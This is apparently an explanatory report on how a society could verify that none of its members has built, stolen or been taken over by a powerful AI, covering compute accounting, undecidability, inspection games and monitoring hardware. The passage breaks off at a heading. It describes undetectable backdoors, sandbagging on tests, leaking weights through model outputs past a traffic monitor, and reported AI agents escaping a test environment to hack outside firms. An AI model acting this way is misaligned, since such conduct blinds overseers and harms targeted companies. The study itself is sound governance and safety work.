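# How a society could verify that none of its members has become a powerful AI

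## What would have to be shown, and about whom

Verifying a claim means checking it without having to trust whoever makes it. Here the claim is that no member of a given society has become a powerful AI. The society might be a village, a company or a state. Its members are whatever belongs to it and can act within it, including people, firms, online accounts, agencies and the organs of the state. "Powerful AI" means an AI system above some agreed line, and much depends on where that line is set. The operator runs the computers, and the verifier checks what the operator says about them. A government can act as verifier for its companies, and an international body can do so for governments.

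Researchers have worked on parts of this problem for only a few years. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) counted only a handful of papers from 2023 to 2025 that dealt explicitly with verifying rules on the most advanced AI.

Demand for an answer has grown faster than the research. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that now has 1,386 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signers think AI research may soon be automated, and they see a real risk that progress would then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They write that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress"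 and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, but a policy specialist who had talked to many of them said they want the option, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). A week before the statement, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

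The statement doesn't mention verification, but it is hard to see how the tools could work without it. A company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals. For this reason, experts told Nolan, the companies want neutral, government-backed rules and a way to verify that a slowdown is happening. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that outside evaluators work inside each AI company with roughly the access of an employee, and called this "the key step for verifiability". He expects verification to be a serious challenge in agreements with authoritarian governments. Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a stop or a pause as infeasible and undesirable and argued for speed limits on AI that improves AI. A speed limit needs the same kind of proof as a ban, because someone has to show that nobody is secretly exceeding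 it.

That is a claim of absence, which is harder to prove than a claim of presence. If inspectors open a warehouse and find ten thousand AI chips at work on an unreported model, they have proved presence. Finding the warehouse empty settles very little, because the chips may be in the next one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* makes the same point with unicorns, which may always exist somewhere people have not looked. Veterinary scientists face this problem when they certify a herd as free of a disease. To be certain, they would have to examine every animal with a test that never errs, and *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* rules out both. A society looking for powerful AI has a harder task than the vets, because what it is looking for may be deliberately hidden. A search that finds nothing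 still counts as evidence, but only to the extent that it would probably have found the AI had it been there.

### Four ways of becoming a powerful AI

Today's AI systems are made by training, in which AI chips (processors that do enormous numbers of simple calculations at once) adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. The file that holds the weights is the trained model. Running the model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. Compute is the processing used in both training and inference, and its unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips running for months. One copy of the trained model runs on a small fraction of those chips, and whoever has the file can run it. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

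The most obvious way for a member to "become" a powerful AI, in the loose sense used here, is to build one. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers three kinds of violator: a state with a secret project, an established AI company that generally obeys the law, and rogue academics or others with few resources. The verifier knows where the company is and can arrange inspections, but the main difficulty with a secret project is learning that it exists. Building a powerful AI requires rare skills. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people worldwide matter to frontier research, though the estimate ranges from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is counted. An inspectorate could use a list of tens of thousands of people, but the list would stop being useful once AI systems do the research, because they are easy to copy and, as Scher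 points out, considerably harder to detect than human researchers.

A member can also steal or buy a copy of a model that somebody else built, or download one whose weights the developer has published. Because the training happened outside the society, the society has no months of heavy chip use to detect, which might have exposed a builder.

A member could also come under the control of an AI. A firm may keep its staff, premises and directors while an AI system in effect takes the decisions, because the directors approve whatever it recommends or because it operates their accounts. Such control comes in degrees. Many organisations already rely on AI for advice, and there is no obvious point at which taking advice becomes obeying. The controlling system may also run on computers in another country, in which case even a perfect inventory of the society's own chips would not include it.

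Last, the member may have been an AI all along, such as an account, a remote contractor or a registered company with no human being behind it. The comparison with the herd fails here because the vet knows that the animals on the list are animals, whereas the membership roll may already include AIs. Anyone the verifier knows only through a screen could be one.

These routes can combine. A stolen copy could rent computers under a false name, and a check aimed at builders would not cover it.

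### Where the line runs

A society can define "powerful" by compute or by ability. The European Union's AI Act uses compute as a first screen, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is capable enough to pose systemic risk. Five thousand H100s, a widely used AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, would pass that threshold in about two months if each did about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Baker and colleagues set the scope of their work close to that scale, at thousands of high-end chips over several months. A definition based on ability would instead name tasks, such as finding unknown flaws in widely used software, and count a model as powerful if it can do them.

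Compute is easier to verify than ability because a verifier can estimate it from outside, using chips and electricity, before a model is finished. People worry more about ability, but testing it requires access to the model, so a verifier can't test a model that is hidden.

The compute line and the ability test can disagree in either direction. Better algorithms or data let a developer reach a given ability with less training compute, and a model can also gain ability after training if its operator lets it spend more compute on each problem. Such a model can count as powerful by the test while staying below the compute line. A very large model that only forecasts the weather, or a big training run that went wrong, is above the compute line but poses no threat. Tests also tend to underestimate ability. A model may do badly because the testers put too little effort into elicitation (drawing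 out what it can do), or because the model or its developer arranged for it to underperform (sandbagging).

Baker and colleagues concede that a cap on FLOP or on a test score may not fully capture a goal such as preventing harmful capabilities. They accept conservative thresholds, periodically reassessed, where precise targeting is impossible, and they doubt that any fixed compute threshold can work indefinitely as chips and algorithms improve. To show that no member is a powerful AI, it is more cautious to count a model as powerful if it crosses either threshold. This causes more false alarms, since the weather model now needs explaining. Requiring a model to cross both thresholds would avoid flagging the weather model but would miss the efficient small model, which is the worse mistake.

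The training-compute threshold also has to apply to the model, not the member, because a thief who copies a model has used no training compute.

### Five claims that must all hold

Put together, the four routes and the two lines mean that a verifier who wants to say "nobody here" has to establish all of the following:

1. No compute exists, in quantities that matter, that the verifier does not know about.
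2. Operators use the known compute as they have declared.
3. Whatever lies below the threshold is too weak to matter.
4. The declared models can do no more than the tests show.
5. No AI system acts behind a human identity, whether a person's or a firm's.

Baker and colleagues cover much of what would have to be shown about compute. They divide all large-scale uses of AI chips into those the operator has declared and those it has not. If every declared use complies with the rules and there are no undeclared uses, then every large-scale use complies. A declaration can be false, or it can truthfully describe a use that breaks the rules, such as training on prohibited biological data. Undeclared work can take place in a data centre the verifier knows about or in one it doesn't know about. (They count a large scattered collection of chips under one owner as a data centre.) They propose six largely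 independent layers of checks, from features inside the chips to whistleblower programmes.

Their scheme adapts one that nuclear inspectors use, in which the conclusion about a country depends on the search for undeclared material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reports each year on the countries it inspects. If a country has accepted the fullest access, and the agency has finished its evaluation and found no indication of anything undeclared, it concludes that *all* nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. While the search is still going on, the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions* allows a conclusion about *declared* material only. For 2024, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 of the 137 countries with that access and the narrower one for 61.

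AI verification has the same weakness. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) builds on Baker and colleagues' scheme and proposes devices that record a computing cluster's data traffic. It does not cover undeclared computers. That is a reasonable way to divide engineering work, but someone else must then find any hidden clusters.

Two of the five claims lie largely outside the scheme. Baker and colleagues deliberately exclude small-scale computing, partly to limit government overreach, and they admit that an advanced model might be dangerous even when its operator runs it only on a small scale. Small-scale research matters too, because it can reduce the computing needed to build a powerful AI. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic advances behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of them took fewer than eight H100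 chips' worth of computing to develop, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Research on that scale weakens the assumption that whatever lies below the threshold can be ignored.

Compute records are even less able to establish the claim about human identity, because it can be false while every claim about compute is true. Suppose an operator honestly declares a data centre, runs an approved model there, and rents it to paying customers. One customer uses the model to run a company whose only employee is a fictitious person. The society now has an AI member, but the compute records might show no sign of it, since all the chips are accounted for and the model has passed its tests.

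Since all five claims must hold, strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. Baker and colleagues note that a rational violator will choose the route with the least risk of discovery, so the arrangement's detection probability (the chance that it raises an alarm when a violation is present) is roughly that of its weakest check. If inspections of known data centres would detect a violation nineteen times in twenty, but searches for hidden data centres would succeed only one time in three, the violator will build a hidden data centre and face a one-in-three chance of being caught. A violator could also split a small amount of unreported work between a known data centre and a hidden one, so that neither part reaches the threshold. They suggest allowing a margin, for instance by setting each check at half the overall threshold.

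A verifier who is 90 per cent sure of each of the five claims, and whose doubts about them are independent, should be only 59 per cent sure that all five are true.

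## What theory says about proving absence

One of the five claims is that the declared models can do no more than the tests show. The ideal way to check this would be a program that determines from any AI system's code whether the system is powerful and whether it would do harm. Mathematicians have known since the 1950s that no such program can be right every time.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. If there were one, somebody could write a program that runs the procedure on itself and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, so the procedure would be wrong about that program. Henry Gordon Rice generalised this in his doctoral thesis of 1951. Rice's theorem covers every property that depends only on what a program does when it runs, as long as some programs have the property and others lack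 it. No procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has such a property.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) applied this to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. For any program T, one can write a new program that first runs T and then does something harmful. The new program does harm only if T stops. A procedure that could recognise every harmful program could therefore also recognise every program that stops, which Turing proved impossible. They add that "display superintelligence" is a property of the same kind, so people may not know when a superintelligent machine has arrived.

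As in the warehouse search, proving presence is easier than proving absence. Anyone who runs a harmful program for long enough will see the harm, but no amount of waiting can prove that a program will never cause harm.

### All programs, or this one

The standard reply came within two months, in CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, whereas an engineer usually wants to know about a particular one. A program that prints a single harmless line and stops is perfectly predictable. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement either, and Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Alfonseca and colleagues had seen this coming, and assumed that a superintelligence would be able to run any program whatever as part of its own working.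 CSER answered that engineers could design it not to. (CSER also conceded that a complex AI may be very hard to predict in practice.)

An example in the original paper now supports the reply to it. The fifth Busy Beaver number is the largest number of steps that a certain kind of very simple computer, with five internal states and two symbols, can run before it stops. No general method finds such numbers for machines of every size. In 2021, when the five-state case was still open, Alfonseca and colleagues mentioned about 40 machines that nobody had been able to prove would run forever. Xu (2024), in *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number*, proved that one of the two hardest never stops. The bbchallenge Collaboration, Blanchard and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, then settled the whole case with a computer-checked proof that the number is 47,176,870,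 as conjectured. They used methods that covered large families of machines and analysed the most difficult ones individually.

In principle, a verifier could do the same with a fixed AI system by checking it on every possible input, because a real computer is finite. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts this but shows that the work is intractable in the worst case. A model that accepts prompts of 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 100,000, for example, has 10^5,000 possible prompts. Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can tell, for every system that rewrites itself, whether a safety property will still hold after the next rewrite. The reply about particular programs applies here too, since a verifier can examine or forbid a particular update, but a certificate then covers only the version checked.

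Another way round the theorem is to allow only systems that are easy to check. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that the general problem is undecidable and proposes building AI from a finite set of operations that are each proven safe, while guaranteeing that the system always stops. A society that adopted this rule could treat any unapproved system as a violation without having to prove it dangerous. But developers don't build today's leading models this way, and the rule wouldn't help find a model that its owner never submitted.

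The theorem matters less for this report's question than the title of the 2021 paper suggests. It applies only to behaviour. The compute used to train a model and the number of chips in a building are not behaviour, so the theorem does not apply to a definition of powerful AI based on compute. Where it does apply, Alfonseca and colleagues allow for approximate methods with an error rate that can be arbitrarily small but never zero. A society willing to accept 99 per cent accuracy could use such methods.

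### Models built to pass inspection

Even when a verifier has a particular model to examine, the developer may have built it to defeat the examination. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model is as accurate as promised, but the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits. Such a hidden mechanism is called a backdoor. The paper shows that the bank has no efficient way of finding the backdoor under standard cryptographic assumptions, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

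If the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, the company can put a backdoor in any model. The method relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature, so the bank would have to forge one to trigger the backdoor. That is infeasible if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. An inspector with access to the weights might still notice the part of the model that checks signatures, since Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it.

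They also found backdoors that stay undetectable even to someone with full access to the weights and the training data, but only in a narrow class of models, namely networks with a single hidden layer built on randomly chosen features. The company follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers that go into it. In one version, distinguishing the doctored numbers from truly random ones would require solving lattice problems, which also underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The other version relies on the difficulty of finding a tightly connected group hidden in a large random network (the "planted clique" problem).

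*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the class to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random compression of the input and whose later layers neither stretch nor squeeze distances too much. The holder of the key can find pairs of very different inputs that produce almost the same output. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could barely tell a backdoored network from an honest one, because honest networks of this type also contain such pairs.

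These results do not prove that someone could hide a powerful AI inside a model that looks weak. The constructions that stay undetectable even under full access to the model alter particular outputs, and they need random layers that training leaves unchanged, which leading language models do not have. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) comes closer. It proves that a secret supplied after testing can switch on unsafe behaviour that no efficient tester could have detected, but it assumes the tester sees only the model's outputs. A model can also sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests, without any cryptography. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) states the general limit that behavioural tests cannot set an upper bound on a model's ability unless the model cooperates.

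Many backdoors, however, get into a model through poisoned training data, meaning examples that someone has labelled to teach the model a secret trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a backdoor taught only through such labels cannot have the protection of a cryptographic key. The attacker can install a trigger only if the training run can learn it from the examples, so a defender with equally many examples could repeat the run and learn it too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights each, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

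This proof would reassure a developer worried about tampered data more than a society worried about the developer. The defender in the proof already has examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, while a verifier may not know that a backdoor exists. A dishonest developer also isn't limited to changing labels, since it controls the random numbers and can write to the weights directly.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest monitoring the training instead of searching the finished model. The developer would prove that it ran the agreed procedure, and the verifier would supply the random numbers for training or ensure that several parties generated them jointly. They admit that this works far better for a company that only rents out computing power than for one that contributes its own expertise. The method also can't help with a model that somebody has already trained in secret or stolen.

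### What a clean pass is worth

Suppose now that the verifier can test all 10,000 members of the society. Each member has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hiding a powerful AI, independently of the others, so on average there are ten violators. The test catches 90 per cent of violators and never accuses an innocent member. The verifier tests everyone and finds no violators.

For any one member, the chance of hiding an AI despite having passed is

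(0.001 × 0.1) / (0.001 × 0.1 + 0.999) ≈ 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. That sounds excellent. But the claim is about all 10,000 members at once, and the chance that every one of them is clean is

(1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.37.

Even after a perfect result from a good test, the verifier should think it more likely than not that somebody is hiding a powerful AI. But the test has greatly raised the chance that nobody is hiding one, which was about 1 in 22,000 beforehand.

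A shortcut gives nearly the same answer. The expected number of violators left after every member passes the test is the number of members times the chance that each is a violator times the chance that the test misses a violator, which here is 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 1. The chance that there are none is about e^−1, or 37 per cent. To raise that chance to 99 per cent, the expected number has to fall to about 0.01, which means the test must detect 99.9 per cent of violators. The original test would give the same confidence if violators were a hundred times rarer.

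| Chance that a given member is a violator | Test catches 90% | Test catches 99% | Test catches 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

*Chance that none of 10,000 members is hiding a powerful AI, after all of them have passed.*

Real tests also flag innocent people. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the test flags about 100 of the 9,990 honest members along with 9 of the 10 violators, so about eleven out of every twelve accusations are wrong. It still misses one violator, and it would almost certainly flag someone even if there were no violators at all. A second test with the same error rates, applied only to those flagged, would leave about one honest member and eight violators under suspicion, wrongly clearing one violator the first test had caught. This works only if the two tests' errors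 are independent. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026), which deals with AI-written text in academic publishing, recommends that a detector report "insufficient evidence" where violations are rare and the evidence is weak, because most of its guesses would be wrong and would harm innocent people.

The assumption that members act independently is doubtful, since firms share suppliers and owners. Suppose that the 10,000 members form 1,000 groups of ten, and that in each group either all ten are hiding an AI or none is. If the average number of violators is still ten, the chance that there are none rises to 37 per cent before any testing. A clean pass raises it much further, because the test has ten separate chances to catch each guilty group. Even if a test that misses one member of a group always misses the other nine, the chance that there are none is still 90 per cent after a clean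 pass. For the same average number of violations, clustered ones are therefore easier to rule out than scattered ones, although missing a guilty group means missing ten hidden AIs.

A single flaw that lets every violator escape detection is much worse. In the original example, a working 90 per cent test would produce a clean pass only about once in 8,100 tries, so a verifier who gets one should wonder whether the test works. Suppose there was only a 1 per cent chance from the start that all violators know a way to beat it. Then a clean pass most likely means that they used it, and the chance that nobody is hiding an AI drops from 37 per cent to less than half of 1 per cent. The obvious precaution is to plant some known violators and see whether the test finds them.

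Often the verifier can afford to check only a sample. If a fraction p of a large population is in violation and the verifier checks n of them at random with a test that never misses, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) applies this formula to messages leaving an AI system that might hide stolen weights. If 1 per cent of the messages contain them, 460 random checks give a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one. If the verifier needs 100 suspicious messages to be sure of a theft, the number of checks rises to 12,460. When a test misses some violations, the verifier has to multiply p by the share it catches. With one violator per 1,000 members and a test that catches 90 per cent, the verifier needs about 5,100 checks for the same 99 per cent chance.

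Sampling is good at showing that violations are uncommon but bad at showing that there are none. With exactly one violator among 10,000 members, checking half of them finds the violator half the time, and 99 per cent confidence requires checking 9,900. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) analyses partial audits of AI-generated documents in this way to assess how far a pass should raise the reader's trust. If a verifier thought it equally likely that there was one violator or none, and checked half the members without finding anyone, the verifier's estimate of the chance that there was none would rise only from one half to two thirds.

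The formula also applies to questions put to a single model. If one input in a million triggers a dangerous behaviour, a tester needs about 3 million random questions, by Srivastava's version of the formula, for a 95 per cent chance of triggering it. Choosing each question based on earlier answers does not help in the worst case, where the triggering inputs are scattered at random among the others.

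### Making violation a bad bet

Members choose whether to violate, and their choice may depend on the inspections. The discussion so far has left this out by treating the chance that a member is a violator as a fixed number, like the prevalence of a disease. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) traces the study of this problem to papers by Dresher in 1962 and Kuhn in 1963, prompted by Cold War arms-control agreements. *Inspection games*, a 2002 survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, reports that this work has since spread to auditing and environmental surveillance. The survey treats inspection as an extension of ordinary statistical testing to cases where an opponent decides what there is to find.

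Let G be the gain from a violation that succeeds, P the penalty for one that fails, and d the detection probability. On average, violating brings in (1 − d) × G and costs d × P. A rational member will refrain when

d × P > (1 − d) × G.

If the penalty is nine times the gain, any detection probability above 10 per cent is enough for deterrence. A test that catches 90 per cent of violators was too weak to prove absence in the society of 10,000, but it is far stronger than deterrence requires. Nuclear inspectors also aim for a target probability of detection rather than certainty.

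False alarms weaken deterrence because honest members also risk the penalty, and a test that accused them as often as violators would deter nobody. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes "imperfect" inspection games that include both false alarms and missed violations. In the example above, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent raises the detection probability needed from 10 to 10.9 per cent, if those wrongly accused receive the full penalty.

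Timing matters when inspections are scarce. In Dresher's game, an inspector has a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer period, and the other side can count them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves a general version. In the smallest case, there are two months and one visit, and the penalty for being caught equals the gain from an undetected violation. If the inspector always comes in the same month, the violator simply chooses the other. The inspector's best strategy is to come in the first month with probability one third, which leaves the violator with an expected gain of one third of the full amount, whichever month it plans for. An inspector who can publicly commit to this random schedule does better, because the other side then has no reason to violate while a visit remains. After the last visit, it can violate freely. A verifier should therefore never let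 anyone know that its inspections have run out.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a hypothetical agreement between two countries to pause the most advanced AI. Each country values mutual restraint at 2.5, a secret breakout that the other side fails to notice in time at 3.2, and an open race at 1.0. If a country caught cheating faces an open race, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the detection probability reaches about 32 per cent. At that level, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. The result depends on these illustrative payoffs, but the example shows that detection good enough to deter cheating can fall far short of proving that no one has cheated.

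In Gan's model, deterrence also gets more expensive as the pause goes on, because chips keep accumulating and a secret project launched later needs less time to catch up. The time available to notice and respond shrinks from 12 months at the start to under 6 after two years, so inspections have to become more intensive. From about month 19, they cost more than the countries gain from cooperating. If monitoring were twice as expensive, the agreement would not be worth signing at all.

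All this assumes that a penalty follows detection. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, leaves open what response to detection would deter a violator. Deterrence also weakens as the gain from a violation grows. A state that expects a powerful AI to bring it lasting dominance might value that gain at ninety-nine times any penalty others could impose, and only a detection probability above 99 per cent would then deter it. As in Baker and colleagues' scheme, even the weakest check has to meet that threshold.

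Where deterrence works, it makes proof easier. If the threat of inspection cuts the chance that a given member is a violator from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, a clean pass on the 90 per cent test gives 99 per cent confidence, as in the bottom row of the table. The verifier would need an independent reason to believe the lower figure, such as knowledge of what members stand to gain and lose.

Some routes to a powerful AI do not involve anyone who weighs gains against penalties. Directors who have gradually come to approve whatever an AI system recommends may not think of themselves as violators. An online account run by an AI with no human behind it has no owner in the society to fine or imprison, and the theory of inspection games cannot settle whether the AI would respond to a threat.

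## Designs for checking AI computers, and laboratory tests of them

Deterrence depends on the detection probability, which so far has been a made-up number in worked examples. Engineers have started to measure it for one of the five claims, that operators use known compute as declared. Their checks start from chips the verifier already knows about, so they cannot rule out a hidden data centre.

Much of this engineering goes back to Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a DeepMind language model. Later reports credit Shavit with the ideas that AI chips could log their own activity for later analysis and that a verifier could re-run parts of the declared work to check the results. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) describes "compute accounting", a way to use such checks. The operator keeps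 a register of what every chip did and when. The verifier confirms that the register is accurate, and then that the hours it leaves unexplained are too few for a prohibited training run.

This is a demanding standard. If an H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as in the earlier example, a training run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year. If the verifier cannot account for 1 per cent of them, the unexplained hours are enough for a hidden run of that size.

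Some checks need no new technology. Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could start at once if operators let the inspectors in. A more high-tech alternative is a chip that proves its own location remotely. Another simple measure is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas a chip that answers a user's question only has to send out text. A group of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and a slow link to everything else could therefore serve customers but could not usefully join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart believe this would require only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to the operator's code. It would not stop small-scale research, since eight chips were enough for about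 half of the algorithmic advances mentioned earlier.

They wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of their other mechanisms needed years of research and development, although physical access to data centres could often make up for the missing technology.

### Six layers

Three of Baker and colleagues' six layers use technology, and three rely on people. The first technical layer uses security features inside the chips. The second and third use separate devices to record either the data passing between chips or physical signals such as power use. The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues argue that each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully developed.

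Overlapping layers avoid the weakest-check problem described earlier, because a violator in a known data centre has to get past every layer that covers it. If three layers each have a 50 per cent chance of detecting the violation, and their failures are independent, the violator escapes all three one time in eight.

Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get round the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress on a long list of problems. They think the three human layers could offer some assurance with relatively little preparation.

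### Checks inside the chip

Some AI chips already have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the chip's owner cannot read or change. Nvidia sells this feature as Confidential Computing, and cloud customers use it to protect their data. It is also useful for verification, because the chip can produce a signed statement of which program is running in the sealed area. The chip signs with a secret key stored in the hardware, and the verifier checks the signature. The chip could also keep a log of its work for confidential analysis later.

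Baker and colleagues think this approach could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, because the computation happens on the chip itself. But the verifier has to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, which may be companies in a rival country. Anyone who extracts the secret key can sign false statements. Baker and colleagues' list of unsolved problems includes how to scan a finished chip and confirm that its circuits match the published design. Older chips without adequate security might have to be replaced.

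*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies signed statements of this kind as "requires R&D". Its main objection is that the sealed areas cover one AI chip at a time, while training a leading model takes hundreds or thousands of chips working together. This objection comes from an earlier report and may be out of date, because that report also said Nvidia had suggested the next generation of chips would remove the limit.

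A verifier who does not trust the chip can put a second processor beside it. This processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. It would sit inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

### Recording what goes in and out

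*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* leaves the chips alone and monitors the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It builds on several earlier proposals, including the "digital perimeters" of Harack and colleagues (2025). The scheme works as follows:

1. All traffic in and out of the data centre passes through a gateway device.
2. The device computes a hash of the traffic, which is a short string of digits that works as a fingerprint. Nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash, but anyone who has the data can check that it matches.
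3. The verifier receives only the hashes. The operator stores the data.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the work and checks that the same inputs give the same outputs.

The operator cannot rewrite the record afterwards, because altered data would no longer match the hash. The verifier never receives customers' messages or the model's weights.

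Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A passive optical splitter gives the operator a copy of the signal that carries the hashes to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that the device sends nothing else. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. The device also overwrites unused parts of each data packet and sends packets on a fixed schedule, since an operator might otherwise hide messages in the unused space or the timing.

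The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. Re-running a model does not always give the same text, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and an operator could hide information in them. The paper estimates this leak at about 0.1 bits per token (a token is a word or part of one). A data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is busy and the operator controls every answer.

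The device also can't show directly what happens inside the data centre. It would make it hard to get the results of a secret training run out, but the run could still take place. An operator who used the new model only on the premises might not need to get much out. The design assumes that guards or cameras prevent data from leaving any other way.

Nobody has built the device yet. According to the paper, a demonstration version should cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and financial regulators and military networks already use the device's main components.

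### Re-running the declared work

The traffic recorder and several other designs depend on repeating a computation and getting the same result. This is hard because computers round numbers after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and an AI chip may add its numbers in a different order depending on how busy it is. A tiny difference can change one word of a model's answer, which then changes the rest. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the same model, given the same prompt 1,000 times, produced 80 different answers, even with the deliberate randomness in its choice of words turned off.

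Their own method tolerates this noise. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so the operator and the verifier first agree on the random numbers. The verifier then feeds the finished answer into a trusted copy of the model and checks whether the copy would have chosen each token. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched. Where they differed, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. When the operator had secretly substituted a version of the model compressed to four bits per weight, 300 tokens were enough to tell it from the original almost perfectly. The method was less reliable at detecting subtler changes. For one model, ordinary differences between two types of chip made a slight increase in the randomness setting hard to detect.

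In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that the noise is mostly not random. Two widely used inference programs gave results that were identical to the last bit as long as the type of chip, the software, the weights, the division of work between chips and the number of requests in each batch stayed the same. The exceptions were a few compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Cankaya then wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates the rounding of four Nvidia chips. In one test on a small language model, it reproduced about 71 million intermediate values exactly.

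If a verifier can predict the rounding errors exactly, it can use them as evidence of what the operator ran. An operator who runs different software, or processes extra requests alongside the declared ones, will usually get slightly different errors. The verifier also doesn't have to decide how much mismatch to tolerate, which would close most of the leak in the traffic recorder.

Cankaya calculates that 3,200 random checks would give a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who misreports one record in a thousand. Fewer checks would be needed to catch a large training run. A run at the EU threshold would occupy the data centre with 100,000 H100s for about 0.8 per cent of the year. If false records covered those hours, and each record represented the same amount of computing, about 580 checks would give a 99 per cent chance of finding a false one. Random sampling therefore works well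 against a violation that needs millions of chip-hours, though it is poor at finding a single violator among 10,000 members.

Cankaya tested only inference. Training involves further steps in which the order of additions can vary, although developers of leading models increasingly use software that keeps it fixed. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that lets customers check whether a company they paid to fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further, did the work honestly. The company divides the model into blocks of layers, records the numbers that pass from one block to the next, and sends the customer hashes of them. The customer picks a few blocks and steps, and a sealed area in a processor repeats the computation for only those.

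In principle, cryptography could replace re-running. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a computation was correct without revealing anything else about it. But Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion weights, so proving an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about a month.

Re-running also needs a computer that the operator trusts not to leak the model and the verifier trusts not to give false results. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order" between rival states. Where it is possible, re-running is the only one of these tests that could help detect the thief as well as the builder. A stolen model produces different answers from the approved model, so an operator who declared the approved model but ran the stolen one would probably fail the comparison.

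### How much work a power meter can rule out

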